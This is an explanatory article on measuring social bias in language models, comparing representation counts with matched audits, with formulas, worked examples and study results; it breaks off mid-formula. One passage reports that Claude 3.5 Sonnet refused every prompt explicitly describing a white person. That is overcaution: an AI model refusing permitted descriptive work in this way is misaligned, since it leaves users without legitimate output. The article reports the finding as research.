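# Measuring bias in language models: representation counts and matched audits

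## Two ways to measure bias in a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies build chatbots, writing assistants and recruitment software on these models, so their output can affect what people read and what happens to them. A language model has a social bias if it systematically describes or treats people differently according to their gender, race, age or other group membership.

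Researchers commonly measure bias in language models in one of two ways. In a representation count, they have the model write text from prompts that name no group, count how often members of each group appear, and compare the shares with a benchmark. In a matched audit, a method from research on discrimination in housing and employment, they give the model pairs of inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as the name on a résumé, and compare the outputs. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

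### How a language model produces an answer

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model. The model divides it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats. The pick is usually random, in proportion to the probabilities. This process, called sampling, is the main reason one prompt gives different answers on different runs. Early picks also affect later ones. Once a story about an engineer contains the word "she", the rest of the story is about a woman. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a chance difference in the reasoning can change the decision.

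A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature T, a token with probability p gets a new probability proportional to p raised to the power 1/T. Suppose that after "The engineer picked up" a model gives "his" a probability of 60 per cent and "her" 40 per cent. Temperature 1 doesn't change these probabilities. Temperature 0.5 squares them and rescales them to 69 and 31 per cent. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so the engineer is always a man. A researcher who counted at temperature zero would therefore report no women, even though the model leans only moderately towards men.

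Temperature also affects decisions. If a model at temperature 1 answers "yes" to a résumé with probability 55 per cent under one name and 52 per cent under another, the gap over many runs is three percentage points. At temperature zero, both versions get "yes" and the gap disappears. If the probabilities were 51 and 49 per cent, temperature zero would turn a small gap of two points into a "yes" for one name and a "no" for the other.

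Even at temperature zero, a model may not give the same answer every time, because small rounding differences on a provider's servers can change the result when two options are nearly tied. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran fourteen models at temperature zero and treated each decision as deterministic. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, were more cautious. They noted that identical requests can return different outputs, and they repeated some prompts unchanged to see how much the answers varied. The rate at which answers change on such repeats is the noise floor, which researchers need to know before they can interpret a difference between two groups.

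During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text and picks up that text's associations between groups and occupations. Developers then post-train the model, adjusting it with examples of good answers and with ratings or automatic scores of its outputs. Post-training can change how the model handles race and gender even though the pretraining text stays the same. Gao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this explains why the one 2023 model in their audit advanced white-named candidates more often, while the later models showed no gap or the opposite one. A bias measurement therefore applies to a particular version of a model, at a particular temperature, with a particular prompt.

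### Two kinds of harm

Not every difference between groups in a model's output is a harm. Researchers usually divide harms into two kinds, allocational and representational, a division that *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) credits to 2017 work by Solon Barocas and others. Most later work on language models repeats the definitions in *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020). Allocational harm arises when an automated system unfairly distributes resources, such as credit, or opportunities, such as jobs, between social groups. Representational harm arises when a system shows some groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist.

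An allocational harm has a victim one could in principle identify, such as an applicant who did not get an interview. Representational harm is more diffuse. The concern is that thousands of stories with male engineers may shape readers' ideas of who engineers are, even though no single story does identifiable harm to any reader. Blodgett and colleagues include among the representational harms language that misrepresents how social groups are distributed in the population. Of these harms, this is the one a representation count comes closest to measuring.

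The definition of representational harm is not fully settled. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) argues that many definitions are under-specified and that some conflate a system's behaviour with its effects. This criticism applies to a definition quoted in *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of measures used in AI ethics. By that definition, representational harm occurs when a system reinforces the subordination of social groups. Counting the women in a thousand generated stories measures the system's behaviour, but to show that the stories reinforced anyone's subordination, a researcher would also have to study their readers.

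The same review lists 104 measures of representational harm. Many of them could signal more than one type of harm, so the review classified each measure by how its original paper had framed it. Researchers who find a gap between groups still have to argue that it represents a particular harm.

### The question each method answers

A representation count measures how often each group appears in a model's output when the prompt names no group. A researcher runs a prompt such as "Write a short story about an engineer" N times, or runs N variations of it, and records the group of each engineer. If n of the engineers are women, their share is n/N. The researcher compares this share with a reference distribution, which is the set of shares chosen as the standard, such as parity, census figures or labour statistics. The count only describes the output until someone has defended that standard, and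 only then is it a finding of bias.

A matched audit measures how a model's decisions change when only the cue changes. The cue is the detail that signals a group, such as a name or a pronoun, and the base profile is the résumé, loan file or case description that stays the same around it. The auditor gives the model each base profile once with each cue. If the two versions receive different decisions, they form a discordant pair. Let b be the number of discordant pairs in which only the first group's version succeeds, c the number in which only the second group's does, and n the number of all pairs. The gap in success rates between the groups is (b − c)/n. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the 2023 model, GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced only the white-named version in 953 pairs and only the Black-named version in 443, out of 24,024 pairs. The gap is 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

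That calculation requires no outside benchmark, because the two versions of the profile are compared with each other. The result applies only to the decision the researcher posed and the profiles the researcher supplied. It does not show whom the model would write about when the prompt leaves that open.

A matched audit can measure representational as well as allocational harm, because any output can serve as its outcome. The two methods therefore do not correspond exactly to the two kinds of harm. Keita and colleagues had five models estimate a salary for each version of a résumé and write a short rationale. The salaries bear on allocation. The rationales bear on portrayal, and they used more adjectives of warmth and fewer of agency for female versions. That difference largely followed descriptive words the researchers had put into the résumés. A representation count is more limited because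 it measures who appears in a model's output, not how the model treats an applicant whose résumé it has been given.

### Where matched audits came from

Matched audits are decades older than language models. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) traces the first published mention of a housing audit to a 1956 newspaper article about tests that a civil rights committee ran in Manhattan in 1953 and 1954. A Black tester or couple went to an estate agent's office to ask about apartments of a certain type, and a white tester then went to the same office with the same request. In the main round of tests, the committee found discrimination at 22 of 27 firms.

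The US Department of Housing and Urban Development applied the method nationally. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets*, Wienk, Reid and colleagues (1979) report on 3,264 audits that about 300 white and 300 Black auditors carried out in 40 metropolitan areas in May and June 1977. Supervisors matched the auditors in each pair on sex, age, general appearance, income and family size. Both asked for identical housing, and each filled in a report form without consulting the other. The main outcome was an index of housing availability, built from items such as whether the agent said anything was available and how many homes the agent volunteered.

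In the rental market, the index favoured the white auditor in 48 per cent of audits, the Black auditor in 21 per cent, and neither in the rest. Wienk and colleagues subtracted the second figure from the first and reported discrimination of 27 per cent. For house sales the figures were 39 and 24 per cent, a net 15 per cent. This calculation is the same as (b − c)/n and serves the same purpose. Two visits to one office can go differently because a flat was let in between or a different agent was at the desk. If such accidents help each side equally often, subtraction removes their effect. Sampling can cause similar chance differences between a language model's responses.

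The net figure is an average difference in treatment. It equals the share of agents who discriminate only if every audit that favoured the Black auditor was an accident, and an equal number of accidents favoured the white auditor. Wienk and colleagues treated the two as equal when they reasoned that if 27 per cent of agents discriminate, a Black renter who visits four of them has a 72 per cent chance of meeting discrimination at least once.

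Another difficulty with in-person audits is that researchers cannot randomly assign race to auditors, so some other difference between the two people may explain how agents treated them. Oh and Yinger report that some scholars consider unmatched traits an important source of error, though Yinger had earlier argued that they are not. Auditors also usually know what the study is about, which may affect how they behave.

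A written application removes both problems. In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers fictitious applications and assign the names at random. Bertrand and Mullainathan ran the best-known one, described in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They took distinctive names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped those that people in a Chicago street survey did not readily connect with the intended race. Most advertisements received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and one of each pair had an African-American-sounding name.

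Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time and those with African-American-sounding names 6.45 per cent, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50 to 10.79 per cent for white-sounding names, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 per cent for African-American-sounding names. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that they measured callbacks rather than job offers or wages, that newspaper advertisements are only one of several ways to find work, and that a name suggests race without stating it and may suggest other things too.

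In the largest of the three studies, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large firms. Most jobs received eight applications in four pairs, each pair with one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 per cent of the white-named applicants and 23.0 per cent of the Black-named ones. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for the applicants' other characteristics, the region and the wave of the study.

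The gaps of 3.2 and 2.1 percentage points are fairly close, but they differ greatly as proportions. The 3.2-point gap is 50 per cent of the Black callback rate in the earlier study, while the 2.1-point gap is only 9 per cent of the Black contact rate in the later one. Employers in the later study contacted applicants almost three times as often overall. Anyone who compares a language model with "the human gap" therefore needs to specify which figure they are using.

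Later papers do not always report the figures accurately, either. Gao and colleagues give the gap in the study of large employers as 1.6 points and conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap, at 2.12 points, was larger. The study's journal article gives the employers' gap as 2.1 points, almost the same as the model's.

An average can also hide biases that run in opposite directions. Kline and colleagues found no significant gap between men and women overall, but the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies, and some firms favoured men while others favoured women. An audit that pools several models or occupations could likewise find an average gap of zero.

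An audit of a language model can be stricter in one respect than any of these studies, because it can compare texts that are identical except for the cue. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer different résumés, and Kline and colleagues drew ages, degrees and work histories at random for each application. In both experiments the groups were alike on average, but the applications in a pair differed in more than the name. A model that handles each request separately carries nothing over from one to the next, so a researcher can submit both versions of a text and repeat the test as often as the budget allows.

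### Why neither measure can replace the other

A researcher tests two hypothetical models for gender bias in two ways. The researcher first asks each model for 1,000 stories about an engineer, without specifying the engineer's gender. The researcher then takes 1,000 engineering résumés, gives each one a female name and a male name in turn, and asks each model whether to invite the candidate to interview.

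| | Women among the engineers in 1,000 stories | Female-named résumés invited | Male-named résumés invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Model B | 15% | 58% | 58% |

Model A's representation count matches parity exactly, but the model invites female-named candidates to eight fewer interviews per hundred applications than male-named candidates. Model B rarely writes about a woman engineer but invites both groups equally often. A schoolbook publisher would have reason to prefer model A, while an employer would have reason to prefer model B.

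The results in the example are consistent because they depend on different probabilities. The stories depend on the probability that the model makes an engineer a woman, while the interviews depend on the probability that it answers "yes" given a résumé and a name. No rule of probability requires the two to be related. A developer could train a model to vary the characters in its fiction without changing how it judges résumés. In real models the two might still be correlated, for instance because both draw on the same associations in the pretraining text. Whether they are, and whether either measure predicts harm in use, are empirical questions.

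Much research has assumed that the connection holds. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and recorded each paper's stated motive and what its technique addressed. Thirty papers cited allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. Fifty papers cited stereotyping as a motive, and 58 offered a technique for it. About one paper in six linked an immediate representational harm to a more distant allocational one in its stated motive. These researchers typically supposed that stereotypes in a model would later distort how résumés were filtered, and often they did not measure whether this happened.

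The survey stops in May 2020, and only 17 of its papers dealt with language modelling or dialogue. The largest group concerned word embeddings, which are numerical representations of words that other programs use as input. The mismatch continued in research on later systems. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) point out that even the four exceptions studied the classification of people's occupations, in a set-up far from real hiring, and they report similar cases in later work. Recent résumé audits come closer because they at least give the model a hiring decision to make.

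Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating representational harms as harmful in their own right, which is an alternative to dropping representation counts and auditing only decisions. They argue that language helps maintain social hierarchies by labeling groups and passing on beliefs about them, whether or not anyone is applying for a job. On this view, a researcher who counts the women in generated stories doesn't need to justify the count by appealing to hiring, but does have to state why the absence of women is harmful and to whom.

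## Counting who appears in generated text

In a representation count, the researcher writes prompts that name no group, samples many outputs, assigns each output or character to a group, chooses a reference distribution, and computes an index of how far the counts are from that distribution. Choices at every step affect the result, and the choice of reference distribution can reverse it.

*A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early count that used very short outputs. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, prompts of the form "The [occupation] was a" and compared the probabilities of male and female words in the continuation. Male words were more probable for 83 per cent of the 388 occupations. More recent studies count the people in whole stories and descriptions, which is closer to how people use the models but makes each step harder.

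### Writing prompts and sampling outputs

For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts about school, work and personal relationships, none of which mentions race, gender or sexual orientation. One asks for a story of at most 100 words about an American doctor who works an overtime shift in intensive care. Half of the prompts are neutral about power, and the other half include a dominant character and a subordinate one, such as a star student who mentors a struggling student. Shieh and colleagues ran each prompt 1,000 times on each of five models from 2023 at default settings, which produced 500,000 texts. The US census is at least a relevant comparison because the prompts specify Americans, whereas stories set in an unnamed country would have no obvious population to match.

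Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested whether simpler bias tests predict results on prompts that resemble ordinary use. They asked the models for bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, short profiles of imaginary product users, and paragraphs for people learning English. They used 40 occupations, half with a female majority and half with a male one, and sampled each prompt 30 or 64 times, depending on the model.

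Two of these prompts also make gender easier to count, because fewer outputs lack a gendered word. The profile prompt asks for the person's gender, and the prompt for learners asks for many third-person singular pronouns. But requiring a model to state a gender may change whom it writes about.

A researcher can often read the probabilities for the next word after a prompt directly from the model. Lum and colleagues point out that counting words in many sampled completions would approach the same probabilities. In a generated story, a character's group depends on a long series of randomly sampled words, so the researcher has to estimate its probability from repeated outputs, and a small sample gives an imprecise estimate.

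A prompt can also specify one attribute and leave the others open. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories about a person with a given attribute, such as a low income, and recorded the protagonist's gender, religion, education and other traits. The result is still a representation count for every trait the prompt leaves out.

### Assigning each output to a group

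The simplest method is to count words from a list. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a set of tests by Liang and colleagues (2022), uses 20 female words, such as "she" and "niece", and 20 male ones. For race, it uses 20 white, 20 Asian and 16 Hispanic surnames, but has no list for Black people. The white list includes Jackson and Williams, which many Black Americans also have as surnames, so a story about a Black family called Williams would add to the white count.

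Lum and colleagues drop any output that has no gendered pronouns and classify each of the rest as male or female. An output counts as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns are male, and as female otherwise. A text with equal numbers of each therefore counts as female, and a story about a girl that mostly describes her father could count as male.

Discarding outputs with no gendered pronoun can change the result considerably. Suppose that 100 stories about a plumber include 40 about women, 20 about men and 40 with no gendered pronoun. Women then account for 40 per cent of all the stories, but 67 per cent of those left after the discards. Both figures are correct, but reporting only the second conceals how many stories had no gendered pronoun, so the number of discarded outputs should appear beside the result.

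The same rule removes non-binary people from the count, and a scheme with only two categories can't show that they are missing. Lum and colleagues drop a story if its only character is referred to as "they". If another character is "he" or "she", they count the whole story under that character's gender. On HELM's word lists, "they" counts toward neither gender. Lum and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a binary scheme, which they chose partly for consistency with earlier work.

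Shieh and colleagues include a non-binary category, which they detect from pronouns and from titles such as "Mx". They trained a language model on 150 hand-labelled examples to find the names and gender references in each text, because existing models did worse on under-represented groups. On 4,600 test texts, 98.0 per cent of the gender references it reported were correct, and it found 97.0 per cent of those present. A writer may use "they" for a non-binary person or for someone whose gender is unstated, so if the method errs, it probably overcounts non-binary characters.

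For race, Shieh and colleagues relied on first names, since 90.9 per cent of the responses referred to characters by first name only. People of several races share most first names, so assigning each name to its most common race would produce errors. Shieh and colleagues instead used fractional counting, which divides each character among racial groups according to how real people with that name identify themselves:

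fraction for a race = people with that name and race ÷ all people with that name

A race's share of the characters is the average, across characters, of the fraction of people with each character's first name who belong to that race. These fractions came mainly from a set of Florida voter records covering 27.4 million people and 447,170 first names. In this data, 88.0 per cent of people called John are white, so each John in a story adds 0.88 to the white count and 0.12 to the other groups combined.

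Fractional counting measures the racial makeup of real people with a given name, not the race of the character in the story. If a model wrote only about women called Sarah, the white share would be 74.9 per cent even if every story said that Sarah was Black. The records also have no separate categories for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin or for Pacific Islanders. Shieh and colleagues estimated figures for these groups from the names of people on Wikipedia, sorted by country.

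The researchers saw almost no names with more than a 10 per cent likelihood of belonging to an American Indian or Alaska Native person, and they treated this as evidence of omission. The data may explain part of this result, because few first names can belong mostly to members of a group that makes up a very small share of voters.

Le Jeune and colleagues used three language models together to extract 19 attributes from each story. A model can invent an attribute that is not in the story, or decline to answer more often for some groups than for others. Manual checks in English and French found few invented attributes and no imbalance in declined answers, but Le Jeune and colleagues caution that this may not hold for the other eight languages.

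A count of explicit terms can't capture what a text leaves unstated, so it can miss the characters whom readers would most readily assume to belong to the majority. In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund found that models writing stories in Swedish and English often treat dominant identities as the default. Liang and colleagues raise the related problem that people may specify "male nurse" more readily than "female nurse", or the reverse, depending on what they expect a nurse to be.

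### Turning the counts into an index

Liang and colleagues use total variation distance to measure how closely the groups' shares match the reference distribution. Let P(i) be group i's share of all the counted words and R(i) its share in the reference distribution. Then

demographic representation = ½ × Σ |P(i) − R(i)|

where the sum runs over all groups. Zero is a perfect match. Liang and colleagues set R to equal shares, though they allow other references. With equal shares, the highest possible score is 0.5 for two groups and 0.67 for three.

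Liang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with four generated sentences. One mathematician "leaves his door open so he can get back easily", another wins a medal for "his" achievements, and a third gives "her" lecture. In the last sentence, a father, a son and a daughter play soccer. The sentences contain five male words and two female ones, so the score is ½ × (|2/7 − ½| + |5/7 − ½|) = 0.214. Counting people instead would give four male and two female characters and a score of 0.167. The scores differ because the first mathematician is counted twice when counting words, once for "his" and once for "he".

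A second HELM measure, stereotypical association, repeats the calculation for texts that contain a particular term. The sentences with "mathematician" have three male words and one female word, which gives a score of 0.25. Liang and colleagues then average the scores over a list of occupations or adjectives. *CLEVA* (2023), an evaluation platform for Chinese language models, uses both HELM measures.

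Lum and colleagues compute three scores. For each occupation, let m be the share of outputs about men and f the share about women, with m + f = 1. Let s be the share about the gender that holds the majority of jobs in that occupation, and a the share about the other gender. Then

- neutrality = the average of |m − f| over occupations
- skew = the average of m − f
- stereotype = the average of s − a

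Neutrality, skew and the stereotype score are all ideally zero. Neutrality measures the distance from parity within each occupation, and for a single occupation it is twice the total variation distance. Because it uses absolute values, chance differences don't cancel out, so it is above zero even for a balanced model. Skew shows whether men or women predominate overall. The stereotype score is positive when the text follows the actual gender majorities and negative when it reverses them.

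The scores can disagree sharply. Suppose three models each write equal numbers of stories about electricians and nurses, with one gendered word per story.

| | Women among electricians | Women among nurses | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype | Demographic representation | Stereotypical association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model D | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
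| Model E | 100% | 100% | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Model C follows the stereotype in every story, but it has perfect scores for skew and demographic representation because its male electricians and female nurses balance out. Model D reverses the stereotype in every story and gets the same score as model C for stereotypical association because, despite its name, that metric measures how uneven the genders are within each occupation, in either direction. Model E has a stereotype score of zero even though it never writes about a man.

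Shieh and colleagues use a ratio instead of a difference:

representation ratio = the group's share of characters ÷ the group's share of the reference population

A ratio of 1 means that a group's share of the characters matches its share of the population. A ratio below 1 means under-representation, and one above 1 means over-representation. Ratios show when small groups are left out. If a group makes up 2 per cent of the population and 0.2 per cent of the characters, the difference is only 1.8 percentage points, but the ratio is 0.1. A few extra characters from a very small group can also produce a very large ratio. A large group's ratio has a low maximum. White people are 59.3 per cent of the population, so their ratio could not exceed 1.69 even if every character were white.

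The measured bias of a set of texts can depend heavily on the index used. Suppose a model writes 100 biographies of electricians, 60 of women and 40 of men, and women hold 5 per cent of electricians' jobs. The table compares this output with one that matches the workforce exactly, counting each biography once.

| Index | 60 women, 40 men | 5 women, 95 men |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from parity | 0.10 | 0.45 |
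| Neutrality | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Skew | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Stereotype | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Representation ratio for women | 12 | 1 |
| Representation ratio for men | 0.42 | 1 |

The 60 biographies of women are a mild imbalance when measured by distance from parity, and they go slightly against the stereotype when measured by the stereotype score. They are grossly unrealistic when measured by the representation ratio, because there are twelve times as many women as would match the workforce. A developer who wanted a ratio of 1 would have to replace 55 of these biographies with biographies of men, which would make every parity score much worse.

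### Choosing the reference distribution

The case for parity is strongest where a text may influence what readers think is possible. Lum and colleagues argue that bedtime stories can affect which occupations children think are open to them. By this argument, stories should not match the current workforce, because children would then see one woman in every twenty electricians. Parity also requires no labour statistics, which may be out of date or unavailable.

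Parity is harder to defend as a target when there are many groups. Shieh and colleagues use seven racial categories, and equal shares would require one character in seven to be Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. The target also depends on how the researcher defines the categories. Splitting one of the seven into two would raise the combined target for its members from one-seventh to one-quarter.

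Real-world shares make more sense where people use generated text to describe a population. For example, a company that designs a product around imaginary users could neglect real customers if the model rarely writes about people like them. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) adds that exaggerated portrayals can distort readers' ideas of society even when the exaggeration favours a minority.

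A researcher who chooses real-world shares still has to decide which population to use. The 60 biographies of women have a representation ratio of 1.2 instead of 12 when compared with a general population that is half female. Shieh and colleagues use the whole US population even for their workplace stories, so they compare fictional doctors with all Americans rather than with American doctors.

Using real shares as a benchmark also raises a moral objection, because those shares may result from discrimination. Wang and colleagues concede that relying only on real data can amplify social bias. Le Jeune and colleagues argue that accuracy and harm are separate questions. People with low incomes do have less education on average, but a model that repeatedly makes poor characters uneducated can still reinforce a class stigma.

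Le Jeune and colleagues avoid both kinds of benchmark by comparing the model with itself. Their index is the lift:

lift = share of characters with trait b when the prompt specifies trait a ÷ share with trait b across all values of that attribute

Lift is a trait's share within a group divided by its share among all protagonists. If 10 per cent of all protagonists work in the arts but 29 per cent of non-binary protagonists do, the lift is 2.9. Le Jeune and colleagues keep an association if it is statistically significant and has a lift of at least 2. They then ask people whether it reinforces a harmful stereotype, so calculating lift requires no judgement about what the right share would be.

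This approach finds links between traits but misses a bias that applies everywhere. If a model made 95 per cent of protagonists men whatever the prompt, every lift would be 1. The cut-off of 2 can also hide strong links, because a lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the trait's overall share. If 60 per cent of protagonists are women, the highest possible lift for women is 1.67, so no association with being a woman could pass the cut-off, even if every secretary were female.

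The best reference depends on what readers will do with the text. Since reasonable people will disagree about that, researchers should publish the raw shares along with the index so that anyone can recompute the index against another reference.

### What large counts have found

Shieh and colleagues looked for omission in the half of their texts generated from power-neutral prompts. White characters had the largest share for every model and topic, from 71.0 per cent in ChatGPT 3.5's school stories to 84.1 per cent in PaLM 2's relationship stories. No other group exceeded 13.2 per cent. The median representation ratio for white characters was between 1.25 and 1.34, depending on the topic, while for the other racial groups it ranged from 0.22 to 0.66. In a later version of the study, *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, they add that the groups rank in the same order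 by size as in the census, but in different proportions.

Women had a ratio slightly above 1, so they were not omitted to a comparable degree. Non-binary characters had a ratio of 0.10. They made up less than 0.5 per cent of characters except in ChatGPT 3.5's school stories, where their share was 3.9 per cent.

The prompts with a dominant and a subordinate character changed who appeared. Shieh and colleagues measured this with a subordination ratio, which divides a group's share of the subordinate roles by its share of the dominant ones. The ratio requires no outside benchmark because it compares two roles in the same stories. In the school stories, Maria was a struggling student 13,580 times and a star student 364 times. Juan was a struggling student 2,213 times and a star student 12 times. Sarah was a struggling student 5,939 times and a star student 10,925 times.

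These results show a weakness in any count that pools all characters. Adding the struggling students to the count would greatly increase the number of Latino characters and bring their representation ratio closer to 1, or above it. The index would improve because the models had put more Latino characters in inferior roles.

Wang and colleagues compared generated people with US survey data and found large deviations in the opposite direction on some attributes. They asked four models from 2024 for 200-word descriptions of people identified either by name or by an explicit gender, race or generation. They also asked for each person's politics, religion, sexual orientation and social class. When given only names, the models described most people as liberal. The lowest liberal share for either gender was 70.6 per cent, for men described by Cohere's Command R+. The models also described most people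 as gay or bisexual, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet described nobody with a Hispanic name as heterosexual.

Shieh and colleagues had found the reverse, with same-gender and non-binary couples in fewer than 3 per cent of the relevant stories. The two studies used different models and asked different questions. Shieh and colleagues inferred orientation from the pronouns of couples in stories whose prompts did not ask about it. Wang and colleagues asked the model to pick from "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual", so random choice would have made two-thirds of people gay or bisexual. Asking directly for someone's orientation may also suggest that it is noteworthy. Neither study alone can establish whether language models over-represent or under-represent gay people in general.

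Wang and colleagues' deviation score is the proportion of statistical tests in which a trait's share differs significantly from the survey figure. For sexual orientation with names alone, the score was 1.00 for all four models, so every test was significant. For religion it was between 0.25 and 0.54. But significance depends on sample size as well as on the size of the deviation. If the real share is 50 per cent and a model produces 45 per cent, the difference is significant in 500 descriptions but not in 50. Wang and colleagues had 500 for each gender in the name condition and 50 for each racial group and generation. With 50 descriptions, they could not have detected the complete absence of a religion that 1 per cent of people follow.

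Wang and colleagues also counted refusals as deviations from reality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every prompt that explicitly described a white person, so they recorded 0 per cent for the upper, middle and lower classes and marked all three as significantly different from reality. The refusals are worth reporting, since the model did not refuse when the prompt gave only a gender or a generation, but they don't show which social class the model associates with white people.

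The choice of names may also have affected the results. All four models made most people with supposedly typical white names Jewish (72 to 82 per cent), and Llama 3.1 made 24 per cent of them rabbis. The models evidently associated the names with a narrower group than white Americans in general, so comparing the results with the religion of that whole population was not a fair test.

Le Jeune and colleagues ran the broadest of these studies. They combined 79 attribute values with 36 situations, such as going to a job interview, and had native speakers translate the prompts into ten languages. Each of 23 models wrote one story per prompt, about 650,000 in all. They report that raw counts differed even between two models from the same company. GPT-5.4 made about 60 per cent of protagonists women, while GPT-5 Mini made about 60 per cent men.

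The study found 1,580 distinct associations, and 247 people in the UK rated how harmful these were. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Each model produced between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) harmful associations, along with about 200 benign ones, such as linking old age with retirement. All 23 models linked non-binary people with the arts, and ten linked high incomes with being Jewish. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

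The counts of harmful associations are probably too low. Associations with women and other common groups can fall below the lift cut-off, and British raters may not recognise a stereotype that is harmful elsewhere. Some associations may also depend on a third trait. When Christians in English stories had little education, for example, Le Jeune and colleagues suspected that the models were depicting working-class Latin American immigrants.

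The language of the prompt affected which stereotypes appeared. About half of a model's harmful associations occurred in no more than two of the ten languages, so a count in English alone would have missed many of them. French, Italian and Dutch prompts produced similar stereotypes, including one about immigrants. A link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages that the models associated with developing countries.

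## Checking how people are portrayed as well as how many appear

A model can write about women as often as about men and still describe them differently. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) measured both how often each gender appeared and how the models described them. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70b for biographies and personas (descriptions of imaginary people) in 63 occupations. Some prompts named no gender, which allowed a representation count. Others asked for a woman, a man or a non-binary person, which showed how each model writes when the user states a gender.

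### The shift towards women

For the count, Mickel and colleagues collected 100 outputs for each occupation from each of two prompts. They assigned a gender to each output by counting pronouns and titles such as "Ms" and "Mr". An output counted as non-binary if it contained a term such as "nonbinary" and had more neutral pronouns than gendered ones. This method was correct for more than 99.6 per cent of outputs whose prompts stated a gender. It worked less well when the prompt left gender open, and the researchers dropped about a fifth of GPT-3.5's outputs because it could not classify them.

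On average, the models wrote about more women than men. In most occupations, including many that men dominate, the women's share exceeded their share of the US workforce, and the shift was larger in GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1 than in GPT-3.5. But the models wrote about no more women than expected among technicians, plumbers, janitors and carpenters. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1 never wrote about non-binary people, and GPT-4o-mini wrote about none in 35 of the 63 occupations.

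Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found a similar shift in story openings from ten models. Women were at least 80 per cent of the main characters in 35 of 106 occupations, and men were at least 80 per cent in only five. The models had added women in almost every occupation, but the order of jobs was still stereotypical. When Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations by the share of men in the stories, every model's ranking agreed more closely with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems than with the share of men in the actual workforce.

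*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) traced the shift through the training of OLMo 3, an open model whose developer releases a version from each stage. It compared the odds that the model would write about a woman, defined as the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man. After the three stages of post-training, these odds were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times those of the pretrained model. If the last ratio applied equally to every occupation, the share of women in a job would rise from 50 to 76 per cent, but in a job that started at 5 per cent it would reach only 14 per cent. Post-training can therefore raise the share of women in every occupation while the model still portrays most carpenters as men.

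The shift also depends on the prompt and the language. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025), GPT-4o-mini skewed male, at 65 per cent, on a different story task. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that models over-represented men when writing film and television material in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili.

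### Finding the words that distinguish two groups

To compare descriptions, Mickel and colleagues adapted a method from Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky's *Marked Personas* (2023). Cheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe people from 15 combinations of race and gender. They treated white people and men as the default groups and looked for words that the models used significantly more often for other groups. For a combined group such as Black women, a word counted only if the models used it significantly more often than they did for white people and also more often than they did for men.

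The words for Black women included "strength" and "resilience", and those for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate". No group's top words were negative in tone. Cheng and colleagues argue that such words can still do harm, because they reduce a group to a few traits and present hardship as something its members should endure.

The method doesn't require a predefined list of stereotypes. Such lists can be misleading. Measured with one such list, GPT-3.5's white personas contained more Black stereotypes than its Black personas, because the model also called white people "tall" and "athletic".

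The calculation uses weighted log-odds. Suppose a word appears a times in n₁ words of text about women and b times in n₂ words about men. To steady the estimate for rare words, the researcher adds counts from a reference text, where the word appears p times in N words. Then

d = ln[(a + p) ÷ (n₁ + N − a − p)] − ln[(b + p) ÷ (n₂ + N − b − p)]

z = d ÷ √[1/(a + p) + 1/(b + p)]

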